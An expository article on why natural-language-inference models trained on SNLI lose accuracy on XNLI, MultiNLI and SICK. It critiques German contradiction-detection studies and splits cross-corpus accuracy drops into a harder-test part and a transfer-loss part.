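# Why language-inference models trained on SNLI do worse on XNLI and other corpora

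## The task, the three corpora and the question

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither, assuming the premise is true. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) defines the three labels in the usual way: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral in every other case. Researchers like the task as a test of language understanding because it involves so little else. According to Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, the only hard machine-learning problem in the task is working out what the two sentences mean.

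Researchers usually build such a system by taking a neural network already trained on a large amount of ordinary text and training it further on labelled pairs. For years the best-known source of pairs was SNLI, the Stanford corpus, whose premises are photo captions. Good models trained on SNLI correctly label about 90% of its test pairs, but a much smaller share of pairs from other corpora made for the same task. Pucknat, Pielka and Sifa (2021), in *Detecting Contradictions in German Text*, found the same problem with a machine-translated SNLI and the German part of XNLI, a multilingual test set, and concluded that the training corpus was "too limited in topics and contradiction types". They inferred this cause from the poor results, which several other causes could also produce.

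### One premise, three hypotheses

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses an example. The premise is the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, since dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the caption doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

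This is everyday inference rather than formal logic, and the contradiction label depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same event. The couch sentence conflicts with the caption only if both describe the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They are a contradiction if there was one boat and neutral if there were two. Neither assuming a shared event nor assuming separate ones works well as a general rule. If annotators never assume a shared event, they will find contradictions only between broad universal statements. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. The Stanford group avoided this problem by tying both sentences to a single photo.

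The *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) traces the two-way version of the task, called "textual entailment", to a 2004 proposal and a series of shared challenges that began in 2005. The three-way version followed in 2008. Contradiction detection, the task in the German work, is a different two-way version that keeps the contradiction label and merges entailment and neutral into "no contradiction". In *A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models*, a follow-up from the same German group, Pielka, Rode and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with two SNLI pairs. The first pair, "Children smiling and waving at camera" and "The kids are frowning", is a contradiction. The second, about a person jumping a horse over a broken-down airplane and a person training a horse for a competition, is not a contradiction.

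Merging entailment and neutral into one label changes what a score means. In a corpus with equal numbers of the three labels, a program that always gives the same answer gets 33% on the three-way task, but it can get 67% on the two-way task by always answering "no contradiction". An accuracy of 75% is therefore respectable on the three-way task but weak on the two-way task. The two-way score also doesn't count confusions between entailment and neutral as errors.

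### How a network learns to output a label

Most of the models discussed here are encoders of the kind that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced. BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers that each recompute the vector for every word from the vectors of all the words in the input, before and after it. Training happens in two stages.

Pretraining, the first stage, needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a blank. The blank never appears in later use, so to reduce this mismatch they replaced a tenth of the chosen tokens with random ones and left another tenth unchanged. They also trained the network to predict whether the second of two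 passages followed the first or came from a random place in the corpus.

XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model that did best in the German study, learned to predict hidden words in 100 languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained it on more than two terabytes of web text, using a single vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and no translated sentence pairs. One network thus handles all 100 languages, so a classifier trained on English sentence pairs can process German ones unmodified.

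Fine-tuning is the second stage. The input for one NLI pair is a single sequence: a special marker at the very start, the premise, a separator, then the hypothesis. The vector for each token is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or the second text. Since every layer mixes information across the whole sequence, the network can compare the two sentences word by word. After the last layer, the vector at the start marker, call it C, serves as a summary of the pair. It has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT. Fine-tuning adds one new matrix W with a row for each label, and the probabilities of the labels are

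p = softmax(C Wᵀ).

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. With three labels, W has only 2,304 weights, but each update also adjusts all of the network's roughly 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 37,000 updates for a corpus of 392,702 pairs.

This procedure includes no definition of contradiction. The labels are three possible outputs, and the updates favour whatever regularities in the training pairs make the correct output more probable. If nearly all the contradictions in a corpus are of the running-versus-sitting kind, training does little to teach the network other kinds. This makes the explanation in the German study plausible, and it is why it matters how people made the corpora.

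### How people built SNLI, MultiNLI and XNLI

For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a caption from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for 30,000 images, but never saw the image. The worker then wrote one sentence that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The labels are therefore almost perfectly balanced. To check them, the researchers had four more workers label each pair in a sample of about 10%. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. The remaining 2% have no usable label, and standard evaluations leave them out.

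Williams and colleagues built MultiNLI (433,000 pairs) because they found captions too narrow. A caption describes a concrete visible scene, so sentences about time, belief or obligation hardly occur in SNLI. Their premises come from ten genres of American English:

- fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides, which appear in the training set and in the test data;
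- the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, Oxford University Press non-fiction and the linguistics magazine *Verbatim*, which appear only in the development and test data.

The first five genres make up the "matched" test set and the other five the "mismatched" one, which measures how well a model handles genres absent from its training data. The writing procedure closely follows SNLI's, with 387 workers writing one hypothesis per label. The prompt is different because there is no photo. For non-fiction, workers were asked for a sentence that is definitely correct, might be correct or is definitely incorrect about "the situation or event in the line". Williams and colleagues had expected the boat problem to return with abstract text, but it mostly did not, and individual workers matched the final label 88.7% of the time, against 89.0% in SNLI. Williams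 and colleagues also note that SNLI can be treated as another MultiNLI genre, "captions", in which case training on SNLI alone means training on one genre out of eleven.

XNLI is a test set with no English training data of its own. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018, *XNLI*) collected new English pairs because the labels of MultiNLI's test set were private. They drew 250 new premises from each of the ten MultiNLI genres and had workers from MultiNLI's pool write three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, which gives 7,500 pairs. At least three of five labels agreed for 93% of the pairs. The labels are again balanced by design, and Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021, *PECO*) confirm that always guessing the most common label on XNLI scores 33.3%. The fiction genre differs slightly from MultiNLI's because all of it comes from one novel, Rafael Sabatini's *Captain Blood*, which is not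 among MultiNLI's sources.

Professional translators then put the pairs into the other languages. The paper gives the number of target languages as ten in some places and 15 in others, but Conneau, Lample and colleagues list 14 on the corpus's website, *The Cross-Lingual NLI Corpus (XNLI)*. With English, that makes 15 languages of 7,500 pairs each, which matches the stated total of 112,500. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately so that no context could leak from one into the other, and the researchers copied each label from the English pair.

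That last step could go wrong, and Conneau and colleagues found a Chinese example where it had. The English "upright", which followed from "standing", had been translated as "sitting upright", so an entailment became a contradiction. They judged such cases rare. As a further check, two bilingual annotators each relabelled 100 random pairs per language, and their labels matched the originals for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. These samples were small, and because French is an easy language to translate into from English, the check supports the French labels better than those for Urdu or Swahili.

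| | SNLI | MultiNLI | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | photo captions | ten genres of speech and writing | new sentences from the same ten genres |
| Mean premise length | 14.1 words | 22.3 words | similar to MultiNLI |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 | none; MultiNLI's serve instead |
| Development and test pairs | 10,000 and 10,000 | 20,000 and 20,000 | 2,500 and 5,000 per language |
| Languages | English | English | English and 14 others |

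Conneau and colleagues designed XNLI for models that learn the task in one language and are tested on it in another, with MultiNLI as the English training data. They also released machine translations of that training set for people who prefer to fine-tune in the target language. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) describes fine-tuning in one language and testing in others as a standard approach, and XNLI as the widely adopted test for it. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) still fine-tunes new encoder models on English MultiNLI before testing them in every XNLI language.

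### What changes between SNLI and a German XNLI test

Under this convention, the training and test pairs share a worker pool, a set of prompts and at least half of their genres, so they differ mainly in language. A study that trains on SNLI and tests on German XNLI no longer controls for genre, workers or prompts.

The genre changes from captions in SNLI to letters, telephone calls and government reports in the other corpora. The crowd workers and their prompts also change, which may shift where people draw the line between neutral and contradiction.

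If the training pairs are English, the language changes between training and testing. Pielka and colleagues avoided this by using DeepL to translate 100,000 of SNLI's 550,152 training pairs into German, so their training set is also smaller than the English original. The test sentences are in German, but their subject matter is still American. For example, one premise from the travel genre is about an area that was close to starvation during the Depression, and its hypothesis states that the world economic crisis lasted more than ten years (label: neutral).

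The translation method also changes. A model trained on the DeepL version learns from machine output, in which Pielka and colleagues noticed artefacts and inconsistencies, and is then tested on text by human translators who translated the two halves of each pair separately. In the Depression pair, for example, the premise has *Depression* and the hypothesis *Weltwirtschaftskrise*, presumably two renderings of the same English word. A model that relies on repeated words loses a clue that the English pair would have offered. Conneau and colleagues' own models, trained on English MultiNLI, lost about three points on test sets machine-translated back into English from the languages with the best translation systems. They suggested that the causes might be translation errors, changes in style, and traces of the translation software that make test data differ from training data.

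Because all of this changes at once, we can't tell from one low score on German XNLI which change is responsible. Genre, or something that changes with it, probably matters a lot. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) used only English corpora, and BERT trained on SNLI still fell from 90.4% on SNLI to 75.5% on MultiNLI. But MultiNLI is also harder, which may explain some of that drop. Williams and colleagues trained simpler networks on each corpus separately, and these scored about 15 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, even though each was tested on pairs like those it had learned from.

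The question is why accuracy falls, and whether missing coverage is the reason. Coverage is the extent to which the topics, genres and contradiction types in the test data also occur in the training data. A contradiction type is what makes two sentences conflict, such as a negation, an antonym, a different number or a fact about the world. If missing coverage is the main cause, errors should be concentrated in the genres and types that SNLI lacks, and adding such pairs to the training set should recover much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy would also fall if the test pairs were harder, if labels meant slightly different things in different corpora, if translation introduced errors, or if the model had learned quirks of how SNLI's workers wrote. More varied training topics would not necessarily fix any of these problems.

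## The German study that reported the failure

The claim that SNLI covers too few topics and contradiction types comes from a group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, near Bonn. In the Lamarr Institute's *Contradiction detection in the German language*, an account for general readers, the group's Maren Pielka describes how software could find inconsistencies within an annual report, compare online posts with reliable news, or check what a chatbot writes. Because German training data was scarce, Sifa, Pielka and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Contradiction Detection in German*, machine-translated 110,000 SNLI pairs and trained four classifiers on both the English and the German versions. They presented this as the first large-scale assessment of the task in German.

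### Four model types and two test sets

Two years later, Pucknat and colleagues asked whether such models are robust to the choice of data and could work in a real application. They compared four types of model, including XLM-RoBERTa and, going by the paper's keywords, SPINN, an older network that combines the words of a sentence in the order of its grammatical tree. They trained all four on machine-translated SNLI, then tested them on the translated SNLI test set and the German XNLI test set.

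XLM-RoBERTa performed much better than the other models. Pucknat and colleagues thought the most likely reasons were its extensive pretraining and its multi-head attention, which lets a transformer weigh every word of a pair against every other word in several ways at once. But the models did not generalize well to XNLI, and the group inferred from this that the training corpus was too narrow.

Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the scores. XLM-RoBERTa differs from a network like SPINN in size, architecture and amount of training text, so we can't tell from its lead how much attention contributed. The explanation about the corpus has the same weakness, because SNLI and XNLI differ in much more than topic.

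### How 86.5% can be a poor score

The abstract of the 2021 study gives no figure for the poor generalisation. Saad Al Deen, Pielka and colleagues (2023) write in *Improving Natural Language Inference in Arabic using Transformer Models* that Pucknat and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.5% for XLM-RoBERTa on XNLI. They don't state how many labels the model had to choose from, and the figure is second-hand, although Pielka and Sifa worked on both studies. An accuracy of 86.5% also hardly looks like failure, since the BERT model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on English SNLI reached only 75.5% on MultiNLI, where no translation was involved.

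A three-way score of 86.5% would be very surprising, because a model trained on translated photo captions would have beaten models trained on suitable data, the machine-translated German MultiNLI. For the German XNLI test set, *Can current NLI systems handle German word order* (2023) reports three-way scores of 76.7% for a smaller German BERT and 84.65% for GBERT-large. It also quotes 81.6% from other researchers for mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *xnli_xlm_r_only_de*, a copy of the smaller XLM-RoBERTa that a user fine-tuned on the German training data, scores 78.6%.

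So 86.5% is almost certainly a two-way score. The group worked on contradiction detection, and XNLI's labels are balanced, so always answering "no contradiction" would score 66.7%. Only the 33.3 points above that floor reflect any skill, and XLM-RoBERTa earned this share of them:

(86.5 − 66.7) / (100 − 66.7) ≈ 0.59.

It therefore made about 59% fewer mistakes than the constant answer. We can't tell from the accuracy figure which kinds of mistakes remained, and that matters a good deal to an auditor. If all the errors were missed contradictions, the model missed about 40% of the contradictions in the test set. If they were all false alarms, it found every contradiction but also flagged about 20% of the harmless pairs.

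The Arabic study is a useful comparison because Saad Al Deen and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa on the same sentence pairs for both versions of the task. It scored 78.7% with three labels and 86.9% with two, close to the 78.6% and 86.5% for German, though the closeness is partly luck. The Arabic results include an F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Together with the accuracy, it implies that fewer than 30% of the Arabic test pairs were contradictions, so always answering "not a contradiction" would score above 70% there.

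To judge how far the German model fell, we also need its two-way score on SNLI. The nearest published result is for English. Pielka, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Linguistically Informed Multi-Objective Transformer Pre-Training for Natural Language Inference*, report that the large XLM-RoBERTa gets 91.5% of SNLI's test pairs right with three labels. Its F1 score is 94.5% for contradiction but only 87.7% for neutral, the hardest label. If the model misses about as many contradictions as it wrongly reports, its two-way error rate is

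2 × 1/3 × (1 − 0.945) ≈ 0.037,

which puts its two-way accuracy at about 96%. Next to that, 86.5% on XNLI is a fall of nearly ten points, from one error in 27 pairs to one in seven. The real fall was probably smaller, since the German model had fewer training pairs and learned from machine output, both of which would lower its SNLI score.

The 86.5% may instead belong to the translated SNLI test set, and Saad Al Deen and colleagues may have attached it to the wrong corpus. They mention it directly after saying that the models did not generalise well to XNLI, where it fits awkwardly. In that case the XNLI score was lower, but this citation doesn't give enough information to work out by how much. It's also possible that the poor generalisation was mostly in the other three models. The simplest reading is still that 86.5% is a two-way score on XNLI, but it is too uncertain to support strong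 conclusions.

If that reading is right, the figure is a problem for the group's explanation, because XLM-RoBERTa might not have done much better after training on the right kind of data. The Hugging Face model, which was trained on German MultiNLI, gets 21.4% of examples wrong with three labels. Merging entailment and neutral removes the errors that confuse those two, which were about 38% of XLM-RoBERTa's errors on the Arabic data and about 57% on English SNLI, judging from the scores above. If the German errors behave similarly, the model would score between 87% and 91% on the two-way task. Training on captions would then have lowered XLM-RoBERTa's score by between zero and about four points, and most of the fall from SNLI would reflect a harder test. This is a rough estimate for the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa. If Pucknat and colleagues used the large one, the drop due to training on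 captions was probably bigger.

### What translation did to the scores

Pielka, Sifa and colleagues had already tested whether machine translation degrades the data. *Tackling Contradiction Detection in German Using Machine Translation* used 120,000 labelled SNLI pairs and measured each method on the original English test set and on its German translation.

The group was mainly interested in recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sentence one word at a time and update a single vector as they go. The version without attention reads the premise and hypothesis separately, and a small classifier receives only the final vector from each. The version with attention also computes a weight for each pair of premise and hypothesis words, so it can match an "orange and black polo shirt" in one sentence with a "green t shirt" in the other. For comparison, the group used two simple methods, one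 based on weighted word counts (tf-idf) and one that averages ready-made word vectors from the Flair software library. It also fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on many languages.

| Method | English SNLI | German translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no contradiction" | about 67% | about 67% | 0 |
| Weighted word counts | 76.0% | 74.2% | −1.8 |
| Averaged word vectors | 77.0% | 78.1% | +1.0 |
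| RNN without attention | 77.3% | 78.5% | +1.1 |
| RNN with attention | 75.6% | 78.1% | +2.5 |
| Multilingual BERT | 85.1% | 74.6% | −10.5 |

Pielka and colleagues concluded that the translation is of high quality because performance is similar on both versions "except for MBERT". But multilingual BERT was the best model in English, and on the German version it lost more than half of its margin over always giving the same answer, ending up level with the word-count model. That loss is far too large to be chance, since random variation in the choice of pairs moves accuracy by about half a point on a test set of about 10,000 pairs.

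The other four methods' steady scores are weak evidence about translation quality. These methods score at most 12 points above the floor, which suggests that they rely on crude clues, such as which words occur in the hypothesis. Such clues survive a clumsy translation. A stronger model gets its extra accuracy from finer relations between the sentences, and translation may well blur those. Alternatively, the translation may have been fine, and multilingual BERT may have been worse at German than at English, or its German training run may have gone badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the group changed the language and the quality of the text together.

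If translation lowered a strong model's score on SNLI itself by ten points, it could also explain some of the 2021 models' shortfall on XNLI, since they too learned from machine-translated captions. It could do so only through the mismatch between machine-translated training pairs and human-translated test pairs. The XNLI drop is measured from the translated SNLI score, which already includes any damage that translation did to the training pairs.

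The group's printed examples from this study suggest another cause. One premise describes a cityscape with four men on bikes, and its hypothesis, "Local robbers escape after stealing an otter", is labeled a contradiction in SNLI. The hypothesis describes a different scene without denying anything in the caption, and it counts as false only because both sentences must describe the same photo. A model that learns from many such pairs may learn to treat an unrelated sentence as a contradiction. If the premise came from a telephone call or a government report, a person might well call the same kind of sentence neutral. Adding more topics to a caption corpus would not remove that difference in what the label means.

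Another example supports the idea of missing contradiction types. The premise describes a black basketball player making a slam dunk, and the hypothesis is "the man is Asian". Both recurrent networks classified the pair as "no contradiction", which Pielka and colleagues put down to a lack of world knowledge. In the Lamarr Institute account, Pielka concludes that users should consider which type of contradiction is most typical of their texts before choosing a model. She left open whether the models would generalise more widely, a question the 2021 study took up.

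### The errors the group collected in 2022

After the poor XNLI result, Pielka and colleagues looked for contradictions outside SNLI. In 2022 they collected German text from news sites, Twitter, employer and company ratings, game reviews and product reviews. For about 10,000 pairs, one of six annotators read a text and wrote a contradicting or non-contradicting hypothesis, and a second annotator reviewed it. For another 31,000, software paired similar existing texts from the same category, and the annotators only chose the label. The group excluded 531 unusable pairs, which left 40,589.

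This corpus is closer to what an application would face, but its labels raise the old problem of whether two texts describe the same event. In one pair labeled as a contradiction, the first text is from a customer who praises a necklace and its fast delivery, and the second is from a customer who complains about long delivery times and the lack of shipment tracking. Both reviews can be true if two people ordered two necklaces. SNLI's photo rule prevents this ambiguity, but the matching software reintroduces it.

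Pielka and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on each corpus and examined the pairs it got wrong. They report trouble with:

- grammatically incomplete or broken-off sentences;
- long texts, and long texts paired with very short ones;
- negations that do not attach directly to the key word of the sentence;
- antonyms and words with several meanings, where the right reading depends on context;
- metaphors and rare or technical terms.

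They write that the worst category was prepositions of place. Their example pairs the premise "Tim sits next to the bathtub" with the hypothesis "Tim washes himself". The intended label is contradiction, but the model predicted "no contradiction". The prediction stayed the same when they replaced "next to" with the German words for "in", "on" and "under". This is a neat test because changing one word changes the meaning. But the group wrote the example themselves, and its label is debatable. Somebody sitting next to a bathtub can wash himself with a cloth. On that reading, the pair is neutral and the model was right about the original sentence.

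The errors taken from real texts are different. In all three that the paper prints, the model reported a contradiction where the annotators saw none. In one, a customer praises a shop's organic oils, and the hypothesis is another customer's story of about 90 words in which a parcel goes missing, a bottle arrives broken, and the shop replaces everything and adds a gift. Pielka and colleagues blame the length and the sentence structure. The model may also have reacted to the contrast between the praise and the mishaps. We can't tell which from the pair alone, and the group did not test whether shortening the review or removing the mishaps changed the answer.

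The study reports that the error rate was greatest for prepositions of place, but it doesn't give the number of test pairs that contain one, how often the model failed on those pairs, or its accuracy on either corpus. It leaves that quantitative analysis to future work. Without it, the listed categories are only possible causes of the failure. Long texts may look hard because they are common in reviews, and a category that annoys a human reader may account for few of the errors.

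Another reason the list explains little of the drop on XNLI is that the group didn't run the SNLI model on the online texts. It fine-tuned one model on the online texts and another on translated SNLI, and analysed each on its own corpus. The errors on reviews therefore seem to come from a model that had reviews in its training data. If so, they are evidence that contradiction detection stays difficult even when the training corpus covers the genre.

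The analysis gives some support to the narrower claim that SNLI is a limited corpus. Pielka and colleagues describe its sentences as simple in grammar and meaning, and find far more varied syntax in the online texts. But they set out to learn whether the two sources contain different types of contradiction, and the differences they describe are mainly in sentence structure and length. They did not sort the contradictions in either corpus by type, although a typology of contradictions had existed since 2008.

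### Why the narrow corpus remains a hypothesis

Pucknat and colleagues varied the type of model and the test set, but not the range of topics and contradiction types in the training data, which they blamed for the drop. To show that narrow topics cause it, someone has to train the same model on a wider range of topics, keep the number of pairs and the translation method fixed, and see whether the XNLI score rises. Contradiction types need a separate experiment, because "too limited in topics and contradiction types" combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. XLM-RoBERTa's pretraining on web text covered almost every ordinary topic, so the model may cope with sentences about charities or economic history but still lack practice with conflicting dates, for example. The opposite could be true of a model without pretraining.

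The group's later work looked for remedies based on this diagnosis. In the 2023 pretraining study, Pielka and colleagues added grammatical and dictionary knowledge by training the models to predict each word's part of speech and its entry in WordNet, a database of word meanings. This raised the smaller BERT from 88.6% to 90.4% on English SNLI and left the large XLM-RoBERTa at 91.5%. They tested only on SNLI, so the results don't show whether the method helps on other corpora. Pielka, Schmidt and Sifa (2023), in *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules*, turned to the training data and generated contradictions of chosen types. Pielka's dissertation, *Linguistically Aware and Augmentation-Driven Methods for Enhancing Natural Language Understanding* (2025), reports that both approaches significantly improve results in German and Arabic.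 These improvements don't show why the 2021 models failed, since extra knowledge or better examples could help with a hard test whatever caused the original errors.

The group could have run a much simpler experiment in 2021. XNLI's creators had released a machine-translated German version of MultiNLI three years earlier. If the group had fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on 100,000 of those pairs, the same number it took from SNLI, and tested it on the same German XNLI pairs with the same two labels, the difference between the two scores would have shown how much the choice of training corpus mattered. The rest of the drop from SNLI to XNLI would have been due to the difficulty of the test. The comparison would not have separated the effect of topics from the effects of writers, prompts and label habits, but it would have put an upper limit on how much of the drop wider topic coverage could repair.

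## Experiments that train on one corpus and test on another

The German study had no control in which the same model was trained on the matching corpus, but a study of English does. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six types of model on SNLI and again on MultiNLI, then tested every version on both corpora and on a third, SICK. Their scores for each pairing of SNLI and MultiNLI let us work out how much of a fall in accuracy comes from the training data and how much from a harder test.

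### Six models on three corpora

The six models cover the main designs of the late 2010s. BiLSTM-max and HBMP are recurrent networks that compress the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors before comparing them. ESIM uses attention to match words across the two sentences, and KIM is similar but also looks up relations between words in WordNet. The other two are ESIM combined with ELMo, a language model pretrained on plain text, and the smaller version of BERT.

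SICK has 9,840 pairs and the usual three labels. Its builders generated the pairs automatically from captions of photos and descriptions of videos, and the labels of many depend on logical devices such as negation, conjunction and relative clauses. One premise is "There is no man wearing a black helmet and pushing a bicycle", and its hypothesis is that one man is doing so. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis considered SICK too small to train on and used it only for testing.

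When tested on data from the corpus they were trained on, the models scored between 86.1% and 90.4% for SNLI and between 73.1% and 84.0% for MultiNLI. On other corpora, their scores fell by 24.9 points on average. SICK raises that average considerably because it accounts for 18 of the 30 cross-corpus tests. Scores fell by an average of about 30 points on SICK, compared with about 17 points in the 12 tests between SNLI and MultiNLI.

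The SICK scores are even worse than they look. Because 5,595 of the pairs are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" gets 56.9%. BERT trained on SNLI got the same score, and the best model, BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together, got 59.1%.

### Splitting the drop into two parts

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the accuracy drop, which is a model's accuracy on the test set of its training corpus minus its accuracy on another corpus's test set. Transfer loss removes the effect of a harder test set by comparing two models of the same type on one test set. It is the accuracy of the model trained on the matching corpus minus the accuracy of the model trained on a different corpus.

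The two measures are connected. Let A(X→Y) be the accuracy on corpus Y after training on corpus X, with S for SNLI and M for MultiNLI. Then, for a model trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI,

drop = A(S→S) − A(S→M) = [A(S→S) − A(M→M)] + [A(M→M) − A(S→M)].

When a model trained on SNLI is tested on MultiNLI, its drop in accuracy has two parts. The first is how much lower this type of model scores on MultiNLI even when trained on it, and the second is the transfer loss, the accuracy lost by training on SNLI instead. BERT trained on SNLI scored 90.4% on SNLI and 75.5% on MultiNLI, a drop of 14.9 points. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 84.0% on MultiNLI, so 6.4 points of the drop come from the harder test and 8.5 points from transfer loss.

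The same calculation works for all six models and in both directions:

| Model | Drop, SNLI to MultiNLI | Part due to harder test | Transfer loss | Drop, MultiNLI to SNLI | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 30.4 | 13.0 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 22.3 |
| HBMP | 30.3 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 21.3 |
| ESIM | 28.8 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| KIM | 26.9 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 24.4 | 8.4 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
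| BERT | 14.9 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

BERT's drop is half the size of the BiLSTM's. Pretraining roughly halved both the part due to harder sentences and the part due to the change of corpus. WordNet did little to reduce KIM's transfer losses, which are only one to two points smaller than ESIM's.

Which direction of transfer looks worse depends on the measure. A model trained on MultiNLI loses little accuracy when tested on SNLI (3.6 points for BERT), while a model trained on SNLI loses much more on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took this as a sign that training on several genres helps. But SNLI is the easier test, so a model that moves to it should gain accuracy. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 80.4% on SNLI, ten points below BERT trained on SNLI, and made twice as many mistakes. On MultiNLI, BERT trained on SNLI made about one and a half times as many mistakes as BERT trained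 on MultiNLI. By transfer loss, all six models did worse going from MultiNLI to SNLI than the other way round.

This does not fit well with the German group's explanation. MultiNLI's training set covers five genres and SNLI's covers one, so a simple explanation based on breadth predicts that models trained on SNLI will have the larger transfer loss.

Ranking models by their drop in accuracy can also put them in the wrong order. ESIM with ELMo had a larger average drop than the BiLSTM (25.6 points against 24.4) because its in-corpus accuracy was higher, but it was more accurate in four of the five cross-corpus settings.

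The "harder test" part of the split also includes the effect of training set size, since MultiNLI has about 157,000 fewer training pairs than SNLI. The transfer loss includes the gain from learning the matching corpus's writers and label habits, as well as its topics and contradiction types. So wider coverage could have recovered at most roughly 8.5 points for BERT on MultiNLI, and the true figure may be much lower.

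### Whether a single genre is the problem

SNLI was collected in nearly the same way as MultiNLI but covers different genres, while SICK covers roughly the same genre as SNLI but was collected differently. All six models trained on SNLI scored lower on SICK than on MultiNLI, which suggests that unfamiliar topics are not the main obstacle. BERT scored 56.9% on SICK and 75.5% on MultiNLI, and the other five scored one to eight points lower on SICK. Training on captions helped little on SICK, where the SNLI-trained models averaged 55.2% and the MultiNLI-trained models averaged 52.2%.

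Much of this is probably due to a difference in what the labels mean, which training on the right topics didn't correct. In one SICK pair, a child runs over fallen leaves in the premise and lies on a leaf-covered gravel road in the hypothesis. BERT predicted "contradiction", which is right under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene, but under SICK's narrower definition the label is "neutral". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis printed only a small random sample of errors, so we don't know how many are of this kind.

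Results within MultiNLI support the same conclusion. When Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on MultiNLI, it got 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one, which contains only genres absent from the training data. Its scores by genre ranged from 67.9% on *Slate* articles to 74.8% on government documents, both of which were in the training data. Its scores on all five unseen genres fell within that range. A model of this type loses almost no accuracy on a new genre if the workers and the writing procedure stay the same.

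Williams and colleagues also trained a simple model that represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors on one genre at a time. For SNLI, they used a random 15% of the training pairs, about 82,500, which is close to the size of each MultiNLI genre. The SNLI model did worse on every MultiNLI genre than a model trained on any single MultiNLI genre. The model trained on telephone calls reached 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a percentage point better than it did on telephone calls. The model trained on *Slate* did best on the 9/11 report, with 55.6%.

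A corpus of telephone calls also has only one genre, so that can't be what sets SNLI apart. Two possible explanations are that captions are an unusually poor genre to learn from, and that training on one MultiNLI genre helps with the others because the same group of workers wrote all the hypotheses. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a model that adds up word vectors may respond to genre differently from a transformer.

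Mixing the two corpora gives another clue. Williams and colleagues trained three models on all of MultiNLI plus a fresh random 15% of SNLI in each pass over the data, so that every genre appeared about equally often:

| Model | MultiNLI matched, trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI matched, trained on the mixture | SNLI, trained on MultiNLI | SNLI, trained on the mixture | SNLI, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
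| Sum of word vectors | 64.8% | 65.2% | 51.5% | 74.7% | 80.6% |
| BiLSTM | 66.9% | 67.5% | 50.8% | 74.0% | 81.5% |
| ESIM | 72.3% | 72.4% | 60.7% | 79.7% | 86.7% |

Adding SNLI's caption data to the training set made no significant difference on MultiNLI, but on SNLI it recovered 19 of the 26 points that ESIM had lost. Because the added data came from SNLI, it shared SNLI's workers and labeling habits as well as its topics. The result therefore confirms that the loss comes from a mismatch in training data, but it doesn't show which kind of mismatch.

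### The same SNLI pairs with different models

In *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, a study for the generalisation workshop GenBench, Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of transformer on the same corpus, SNLI. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders. OPT is a decoder, which reads from left to right and learned by predicting the next word. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. They used two sizes of each model, three ways of fine-tuning and three random seeds, and tested the resulting 72 models on SNLI and nine other test sets.

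These are the averages for ordinary fine-tuning, in which training adjusts all of the network's weights:

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, base size | 89.6% | 71.3% | 18.3 |
| BERT, base size | 90.6% | 73.5% | 17.1 |
| OPT, large | 90.4% | 75.5% | 14.9 |
| BERT, large | 91.1% | 76.6% | 14.5 |
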